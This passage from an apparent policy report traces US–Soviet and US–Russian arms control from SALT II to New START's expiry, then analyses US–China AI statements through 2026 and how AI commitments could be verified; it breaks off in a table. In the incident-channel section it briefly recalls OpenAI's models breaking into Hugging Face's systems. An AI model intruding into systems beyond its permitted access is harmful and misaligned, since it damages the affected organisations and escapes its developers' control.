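Critics in the Senate objected that the treaty did not cover the Backfire bomber and that it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles while the United States had none. They also doubted that satellites were enough to verify Soviet compliance, especially after the United States lost listening posts that followed Soviet missile tests in the Iranian revolution. The Foreign Relations Committee supported the treaty by only nine votes to six in November 1979. The following month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate.

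*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that officials and members of Congress took Carter's request to delay Senate consideration of SALT II as an admission that the treaty could no longer pass. The treaty had been in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the invasion may have affected only when it failed. The Senate never voted on it, and it is unknown whether Carter would have won the necessary two thirds.

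Each government still promised to respect SALT II as long as the other did. Reagan had criticized the treaty as a candidate but continued this policy as president. In 1986, according to Time's *Salt Shaker*, he agreed to dismantle two ageing submarines when a new one was launched, which kept the United States within the missile limits. The Soviet Union also scrapped old missiles and submarines as it introduced new ones, although it did not make the cut to 2,250.

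Reagan ended American observance that same year. On 28 November the US Air Force deployed its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles, which put the United States over the limit of 1,320. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan blames Soviet violations. He cites a second new type of intercontinental missile, when the treaty allowed only one, and the encryption of almost all the radio signals from Soviet missile tests. The Soviet government replied that the missile was a permitted improvement of an old one. Reagan also accuses the Soviet Union of breaking the 1972 treaty on missile defence with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, a violation Moscow admitted in 1989.

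The promise to observe SALT II lasted longer than the treaty would have. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, and the United States did not exceed its limits until eleven months later. But the two sides had no agreed way to settle the argument about the new missile, and an American president could end the policy with an announcement.

### From Geneva to a ban on intermediate-range missiles

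In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 with American Pershing II missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up such weapons entirely, but many critics dismissed this "zero option" as an offer designed to be rejected.

In a joint statement after meeting in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the principle of a 50 per cent cut in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and the idea of a separate interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They also promised that negotiators would agree on verification while they worked on the treaties, but did not specify which weapons to halve. The previous month, the Soviets had proposed counting as "strategic" any system able to strike the other side's territory.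 *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticised this definition because it would include American missiles and aircraft in Europe but exclude more than 300 Soviet Backfire bombers.

At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, the two leaders replaced the percentage cut with numerical limits. Overnight, a group led by Paul Nitze and the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev settled on 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads for each side. They also agreed to count a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead. The leaders agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe and to limit each side to 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere.

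Reagan and Gorbachev left the 1986 Reykjavik summit without a joint statement because they disagreed about missile defence. In 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that might stop Soviet missiles from space. Gorbachev would accept the proposed arms cuts only as part of a package that also confined SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Soviet officials feared that the United States might strike first and then rely on its defences to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan refused because he thought the demand would rewrite the 1972 treaty on missile defence. His directive of February 1987 described the package as having "as its focus killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative".

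On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from strategic weapons and SDI. Several Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had argued that SDI would not work or that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply, and Congress was restricting the programme's budget and tests. Gorbachev also had a strong military reason to settle, because Pershing II missiles could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. Missile defence mattered less for intermediate-range missiles than for intercontinental ones, so he could make the concession and still object to SDI in the other talks.

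### How a complete ban simplified checking

In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads that the Reykjavik formula would have left in Soviet Asia. The INF Treaty, which he and Reagan signed on 8 December, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

A limit above zero would have required much more inspection than a complete ban. With 100 warheads each, both countries could have kept bases, spare missiles, a training programme and perhaps a factory. The SS-20 moved on trucks, so a satellite image of one in a forest would not have shown whether it was a permitted missile or an extra one. Under a ban, once both countries had destroyed all their missiles, a single sighting would prove a violation. Hidden missiles would also become less useful over time, because their owner could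 not test them or train crews openly.

In the 1960s, Moscow had refused to let inspectors count the arms it kept. A ban also removed much of the reason for that objection, because under the INF Treaty neither side kept any missiles of the banned types, and inspectors mostly visited weapons about to be destroyed.

The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and support sites, with locations, photographs and technical data. Inspectors then carried out several tasks:

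- They visited the declared sites in the summer of 1988 to check the lists.
- They watched the destruction of missiles and launchers, and confirmed that bases had closed.
- They made short-notice visits to declared sites, at first up to 20 a year and later 10.
- They kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to thirteen years.

Inspectors needed to keep a permanent watch at Votkinsk because the factory still made the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile that resembled the SS-20. Inspectors at missile bases could also tell the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

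The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Within three years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors could not search undeclared places, so they could not have found well-hidden missiles. The two governments accepted this gap because a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the balance while both still had thousands of long-range warheads.

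### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Gorbachev announced in January 1986 that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. It first did so that September in a European agreement reached in Stockholm, under which it could not refuse foreign inspections of military exercises on its soil. By the time of the INF talks, the two sides no longer disputed the general principle of on-site inspection.

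The Soviet Union probably accepted inspections for several reasons. It had built a nuclear force as large as the American one, so a count would no longer expose the weakness that Khrushchev had hidden. American satellites had also photographed most of the sites that inspectors would visit. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military, and he needed Western governments to believe him after his government had been secretive about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. The ban also let Soviet inspectors into American bases in Western Europe.

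In 1987 Moscow accepted the American demand for inspection "anytime, anywhere". American intelligence agencies and defence companies then began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the United States withdrew the demand in August. Some of the earlier American insistence on inspection had been a bluff that relied on Soviet refusal, as critics had suspected for decades.

Gorbachev's leadership mattered but does not fully explain the outcome. He held the same views on inspection at Reykjavik, where the summit failed over missile defence. The final step to a complete ban also reduced what inspectors needed to see, so both governments had to accept less inspection than under the American proposals.

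### START and the limits left outside it

The strategic treaty took almost four years longer. In September 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for an agreement on missile defence, but warned that it might withdraw from a strategic treaty if the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. START I, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, kept the Reykjavik limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads.

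The treaty also kept the bomber rule from Reykjavik. A bomber that could carry a dozen bombs counted as one warhead, so the United States could keep well over 6,000 weapons under the 6,000 limit. The rules for ballistic missiles were stricter. Each country declared how many warheads each type of missile carried, and inspectors could look under the nose cone of a chosen missile to check that it carried no more. The parties also had to share recordings of the radio signals from their missile tests and could no longer encrypt most of those signals, which settled an old complaint about SALT II.

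The 1991 START treaty did not settle the two disputes of 1974, over Backfire bombers and cruise missiles, in its text. The Soviet Union promised in a separate declaration to keep its Backfires below a fixed number and not give them intercontinental range. Both sides also made declarations about sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles, because they could not agree on how to verify a limit. Moving the hardest items into political promises allowed them to finish the treaty, as Carter and Brezhnev had done with Backfire in Vienna in 1979.

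START I then took more than three years to enter into force. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three had to join the treaty and promise to give up nuclear weapons, and Ukraine did not complete the process until 5 December 1994.

### The condition in the Helsinki statement

In January 1993 Russia and the United States signed START II, which would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, but the Russian parliament, the Duma, did not. Russia kept most of its warheads on the missiles the treaty would ban. It would have needed to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted level, which it could not afford.

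Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin tried to solve this at Helsinki on 21 March 1997. They agreed on the main terms of a START III treaty:

- Each side would have no more than 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007.
- For the first time, the two sides would open their stocks of strategic warheads to some checking and destroy warheads as well as launchers.
- Russia would get until the end of 2007, five years longer than planned, to carry out START II.

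The lower ceiling planned for START III meant that Russia would not have to build up to the START II level. But under the statement, negotiations on START III would begin only once START II had entered into force, so Russian deputies had to approve a treaty they disliked before they could see the one meant to fix it. The American government had an obvious reason for this condition, since Russia might otherwise have kept its multiple-warhead missiles while it bargained for a lower ceiling.

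The condition also made START III vulnerable to other disputes between the two countries. The Duma postponed a vote on START II in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and again the next spring, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. It approved the treaty in April 2000, under Vladimir Putin, but on the condition that Russia would not bring it into force until the US Senate had approved the extension of the deadline and a set of 1997 agreements on missile defence. Clinton never submitted these to the Senate, where leading Republicans wanted to end the 1972 missile defence treaty. START II therefore stayed out of force, which held up START III.

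START III faced other obstacles besides the condition. In June 1999 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to begin discussions despite the condition, and their officials exchanged proposals. Russia wanted a ceiling of 1,500 warheads, while the American military would not go below 2,000. The United States also wanted to change the 1972 treaty so that it could build a national missile defence, which Russia opposed. Earlier talks might have run into the same problems, although in 1997 the two presidents were on better terms and the American plans for missile defence were less advanced.

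The United States left the 1972 treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. By then the two countries had signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. This limit was lower than the Helsinki ceiling, so the blocked negotiation did not prevent the cuts. But the Moscow Treaty had no verification of its own and did not require either side to destroy a warhead. Verified warhead destruction was new in the Helsinki plan, and no later treaty has included it.

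### The end of the INF Treaty

INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and made accusations in return, mainly about American missile defence launchers in Romania that it thought could fire cruise missiles.

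According to US intelligence officials, Russia had used a gap in the INF Treaty, which allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for use at sea or in the air. Russia tested the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher and then over a short distance from a mobile one. Neither test alone proved a violation, but together they showed that a mobile launcher could fire a missile with a banned range.

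National technical means had therefore detected the problem but did not settle the argument. The United States would not publish much of its evidence, and Russia offered to show the missile in its container, which would not let anyone measure its range. NATO governments supported the American finding. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if correct, would confirm the American finding.

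The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. American officials also wanted to leave because the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles in the range it covered. Within weeks of withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia said for several years that it would not deploy such missiles first, then ended that promise in August 2025.

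### New START and its expiry

That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev had signed in April 2010. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. The launcher cap was meant to prevent breakout, a sudden move past the agreed limits.

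New START counted the actual number of warheads on each missile, whereas START I assigned a number to each missile type. Each bomber, however, counted as one warhead. Counting the warheads on missiles required inspectors, who received a list of the warheads on each missile when they arrived at a base, then chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end. The host country could cover these objects to hide their design. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

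Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty in January 2021 by an exchange of notes, as *Life after New START* recounts, but the text permitted only one extension. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. Thomas Wright, a former Biden administration official, called the remaining years a "zombie extension" in comments to RFE/RL.

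Still, both sides seem to have kept roughly to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists quotes US reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above them, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. American officials made this judgement without inspectors, which suggests that satellites and other intelligence can detect a large violation but leave doubt about a small one.

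In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter it "sounds like a good idea to me". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that there was no dialogue. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, while Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

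On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). China has refused to join, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In them, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to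 comply with the declaration.

The first sentence of the Shenzhen declaration comes from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement, as *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out. But Reagan and Gorbachev also named a size for the cuts and a separate agreement to pursue, and their negotiators were already meeting. The Shenzhen declaration gives negotiators nothing comparable to work on.

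Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests a modest next step: the presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the others did. The United States last reported 659 and Russia 540, both in September 2022, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492. No country would have to scrap anything, and the counting could be done by satellite. In late 2009, as START I was about to expire, the White House proposed a similar political promise to stay within that treaty's limits. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. Lewis's proposal avoids that problem because it doesn't require inspectors.

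A promise to stay below 700 launchers would not limit warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, and that Russia could add about 400 to its own. Neither country would need new launchers, so both could keep the promise while their deployed arsenals grew.

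## US–China statements on AI, 2023–2026

China has stayed out of missile talks with the United States and Russia, but it has discussed artificial intelligence with the United States since 2023. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their presidents have raised the subject at several summits. The two countries have no treaty on AI and do not appear to have published a bilateral text on it. The public record consists of separate national statements, some in nearly the same words, and officials' spoken remarks about what the other side accepted.

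A point that both governments publish is better evidence of an agreement than one official's spoken account. By publishing it, each government accepts that others may quote it back later. A spoken account shows only what the official believes, or wants the public to believe, the other side accepted.

| Date and place | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | Government talks on AI | Parallel national statements |
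| May 2024, Geneva | Discussion of AI risks, with no agreement announced | Parallel national statements |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Parallel national statements |
| May 2026, Beijing | A new government dialogue on AI | Remarks by officials of both governments |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Parallel national statements in almost identical words |
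| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Guardrails" for AI | Trump's oral account |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An oral account by the US treasury secretary |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | AI under human control | China's written account of Xi's own remarks |

Both governments have also backed texts on AI alongside many other countries. They endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted. These texts set out general aims and do not limit what either country may build.

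### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the White House saw the summit's main successes as a Chinese commitment to curb trade in fentanyl ingredients and the resumption of talks between the two militaries.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw them more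 as a way to stabilise relations in general, much like earlier talks on climate.

Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily. According to the two governments' separate accounts, the Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments did not announce an agreement or a date for a second meeting.

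On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its summary of the meeting. The United States had made this promise for its own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The Lima statement was therefore a small change in what China was willing to say.

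The promise was also easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. The statement covers the decision to fire but not the AI systems that might warn a president of an attack or suggest a response. It also gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance. Inspectors would need to see how launch orders travel from a leader to a missile crew, which a nuclear power would be very reluctant to show a rival.

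Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks "modest". In 2026, Asia Society still described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended after the change of government in Washington in January 2025, as did the State Department post that had helped to run it. Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to how it was staffed.

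### New talks in 2026

For more than two years after Geneva, the two governments held no official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this remarkable given how fast the technology was developing and how many incidents it was causing. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced the agreement on 19 May in answer to a question (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Malay Mail (2026), he was confirming earlier remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants for the talks.

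The first meeting came four months later, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng were in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

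Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, but in 2026 the governments' chief trade negotiators, Bessent and He, were in charge. The two meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which is an advantage. But because the same officials discuss AI safety and bargain over tariffs, either government could hold up one subject to gain something on another.

### The two texts of September 2026

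The White House published its account of the state visit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh item. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

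| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreed name for the technology | Super intelligence | Not mentioned |

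The passages are so alike that officials must have settled the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

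The two names now mean the same thing in American government usage, so the difference may be harmless. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an "SI incident" must involve such a system. A two-sentence definition would prevent this argument, but neither government has published one.

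The most practical item in the texts is the incident channel, an agreed line of communication through which two governments tell each other about AI accidents or misuse. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

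### Trump's opposition to new limits

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote on social media that AI would be a big subject of their talks but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. The only guardrail he named was the US Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) presents this post alongside the proposal that Bessent had just made in New York.

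Xi did not endorse Trump's claim that China also wanted no new limits. Standing next to Trump a few hours later, he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) presents this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. But Xi did not propose a particular boundary, so Trump's claim is hard to disprove.

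Trump's post and the September texts are compatible, because a government can send warnings about accidents and still refuse to restrict what its companies build. The post does show that the American side did not intend the dialogue to open negotiations on limits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the same point when he warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

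### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Afterwards, there were three different accounts of what the leaders had agreed about AI.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief market report, gives the phrase "minimum guardrails" and notes that Trump did not define the superintelligence they had discussed. On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI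 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he feared it would hamper innovation. He may have meant that he would accept a few rules with China but none from an international body, though this can't be confirmed without a list of the guardrails.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's version. Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" on the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua does not present these remarks as something Trump accepted. In this account, "the two sides agreed" only to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

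Bessent gave the third version in a television interview the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip, but described it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
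- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The three versions would have very different effects. Suppose a warship's defences detect an incoming missile and fire on their own, because a sailor would take too long to approve the shot. The first version would forbid this. The second would probably allow it, unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. The third would clearly allow it, and would also let commanders launch a large operation in which drones chose their own targets. Almost no general would start a war without human involvement anyway, so the narrowest version would change very little.

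On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If Bessent described it correctly, it extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But both governments included the Lima statement in their written summaries, while the only source for the wider promise is one American official.

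### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

The September texts promised another exchange in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

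As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a separate session. The governments may have met quietly, or they may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. That conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which would have left little time to compare testing methods. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

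The US and China have agreed to create an incident channel, but neither has announced that it is open. EconoTimes pointed out that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Two offices could already have a private arrangement.

Earlier US–Soviet agreements contained specific details that the US–China statements on AI lack. The hot line agreement of June 1963 had an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, and the line opened ten weeks later. In a 1971 agreement, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An officer could compare an event with that description and decide whether to call.

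An AI incident is harder to define. Roytburg recalls that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. If a Chinese company's model had done the same to an American hospital, a quick message from Beijing might have stopped Washington from treating the break-in as an attack. The September texts do not make clear whether China would have had to send one. They also set no deadline, and a warning is of little use if it arrives after the other side has retaliated.

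A government that warns a rival about an AI incident also reveals that a model can break into protected systems and that its developer failed to contain it. The rival might also suspect that the reported accident was really a test or a deliberate attack. This is a mild form of the transparency–security trade-off, because the government must reveal a weakness to prevent a misunderstanding. It will be most willing to do so when the rival is likely to discover the incident anyway.

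A working hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Routine test messages, like the hourly ones on the US–Soviet hotline, would at least show each side that someone was at the other end.

### What each government wants

The United States tries to stay ahead of China in AI mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they sell advanced AI chips to China and prohibit the sale of the best ones. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, describes as the second tier of the American company's products. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the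 rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could otherwise rent computing power they were not allowed to import.

China has long criticised these controls, and loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Bessent argued in his television interview that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, but that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls still hurt China, but Beijing will have less reason to offer anything in exchange for American chips if Chinese ones improve quickly.

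The dispute over chips affects which safety measures the two governments could agree on. A common limit on the most capable models would leave the United States ahead, so a Chinese official might see it as another form of export control. An American official might see any relaxation of the controls as a concession to China in exchange for a limit that it could later evade. Bessent said that agreement on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

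China also wants a larger role in writing international rules. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization offers developing countries a share in a technology that a few American companies might otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as a criticism of American chip controls. Talks with Washington also help China by letting it appear the more responsible of the two powers without restricting its own AI programme.

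The American government is wary of international bodies. Stan reports that it asked the G20 not to govern AI, and in February 2025 it declined to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. American companies are less united. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council on 23 September for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

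A dialogue and an alert channel suit both governments because they can have both without settling these disputes. The United States keeps its export controls and its freedom to build AI, while China gets regular meetings without having to open its laboratories.

### Comparison with the principles of 1961

| Feature | US–Soviet principles, September 1961 | US–China texts, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
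| Form | One text, sent to the United Nations by both governments | Two national texts |
| Aim | Abolition of national armed forces | Exchange of views and warnings about incidents |
| Limits | Reductions in stages, without figures | None |
| Control | Inspectors with access to all necessary places | None |
| Next step | Negotiations among many states, with the membership still open | Another exchange by or in November |
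| Known disagreement | Published in letters about retained arms | Different names for the technology |

In 1961, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on far more than the American and Chinese governments have on AI. They also published their main disagreement, so other governments knew from the first day what the Geneva negotiators would have to settle. The US–China texts contain no disputed sentence because they do not cover the subjects on which the two governments would disagree.

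More detail did not produce a treaty in 1961, however, and the AI texts have one advantage over the older principles. Two governments can set up a telephone line and hold a meeting without much trust, because they do not have to count anything and neither side becomes weaker if the other cheats. The hot line is a better comparison, since it did not depend on the rest of the disarmament plans. If the incident channel works, it will be a similarly modest success. The hot line did not limit missiles, and a working incident channel would not be evidence that the two governments can limit AI.

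The current statements are also further from a binding treaty than the eight principles of 1961 were. Those principles named the obligations that a treaty would contain, whereas American and Chinese negotiators would still have to decide which AI systems or uses to restrict before they could work out how to verify the restriction.

### Whether modest talks lead to commitments

Supporters of the talks think small, regular contacts make larger agreements possible. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Xiao argues that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete, without waiting for trust. Officials who have compared testing methods for a year would at least know what the other side means by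 a "dangerous model". The Lima statement gives this view some support, since it came six months after the Geneva talks and went further than any earlier Chinese statement. It is unclear whether the talks led to it, because nuclear officials had separately pressed for the same promise.

Critics can answer that the talks let leaders look responsible while avoiding commitments. Between November 2023 and September 2026, the two governments announced three times that they would hold a dialogue on AI, but only two sessions between officials are publicly known. After the Geneva meeting, one American expert told Xu and Yang that it had opened a channel for an issue that would need cooperation "for a long time", but no further meetings took place through that channel. The subjects have not become more demanding either. The written record went from human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 to an exchange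 of views in 2026, and the more ambitious promises from Shenzhen were made only orally.

The critics have the stronger case so far on limits, because the American president has said he does not want any and China has not proposed a specific one. It is less clear that the talks have displaced something better, since nothing suggests that either government was ready to accept binding limits in 2024 or 2026 and settled for a dialogue instead. The greater danger is that the public or officials will mistake an announced channel for a working one. During an incident, a government might then wait for a warning that nobody on the other side was responsible for sending.

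## Checking and sequencing limits on frontier AI

The American and Chinese governments have talked about keeping humans in control of military decisions and about warning each other of AI incidents. Researchers have paid more attention to a third possible commitment, a limit on large training runs, the months of computation that produce frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A rival would need different evidence to check each commitment, and some of it would be much harder to get.

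### What an outsider would have to see

| Commitment | What a rival must find out | What it can see today | What inspection would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of military decisions | Whether a person really decides before a weapon fires | Published doctrine, exercises and some behaviour in combat | Targeting software, communication links and reaction times |
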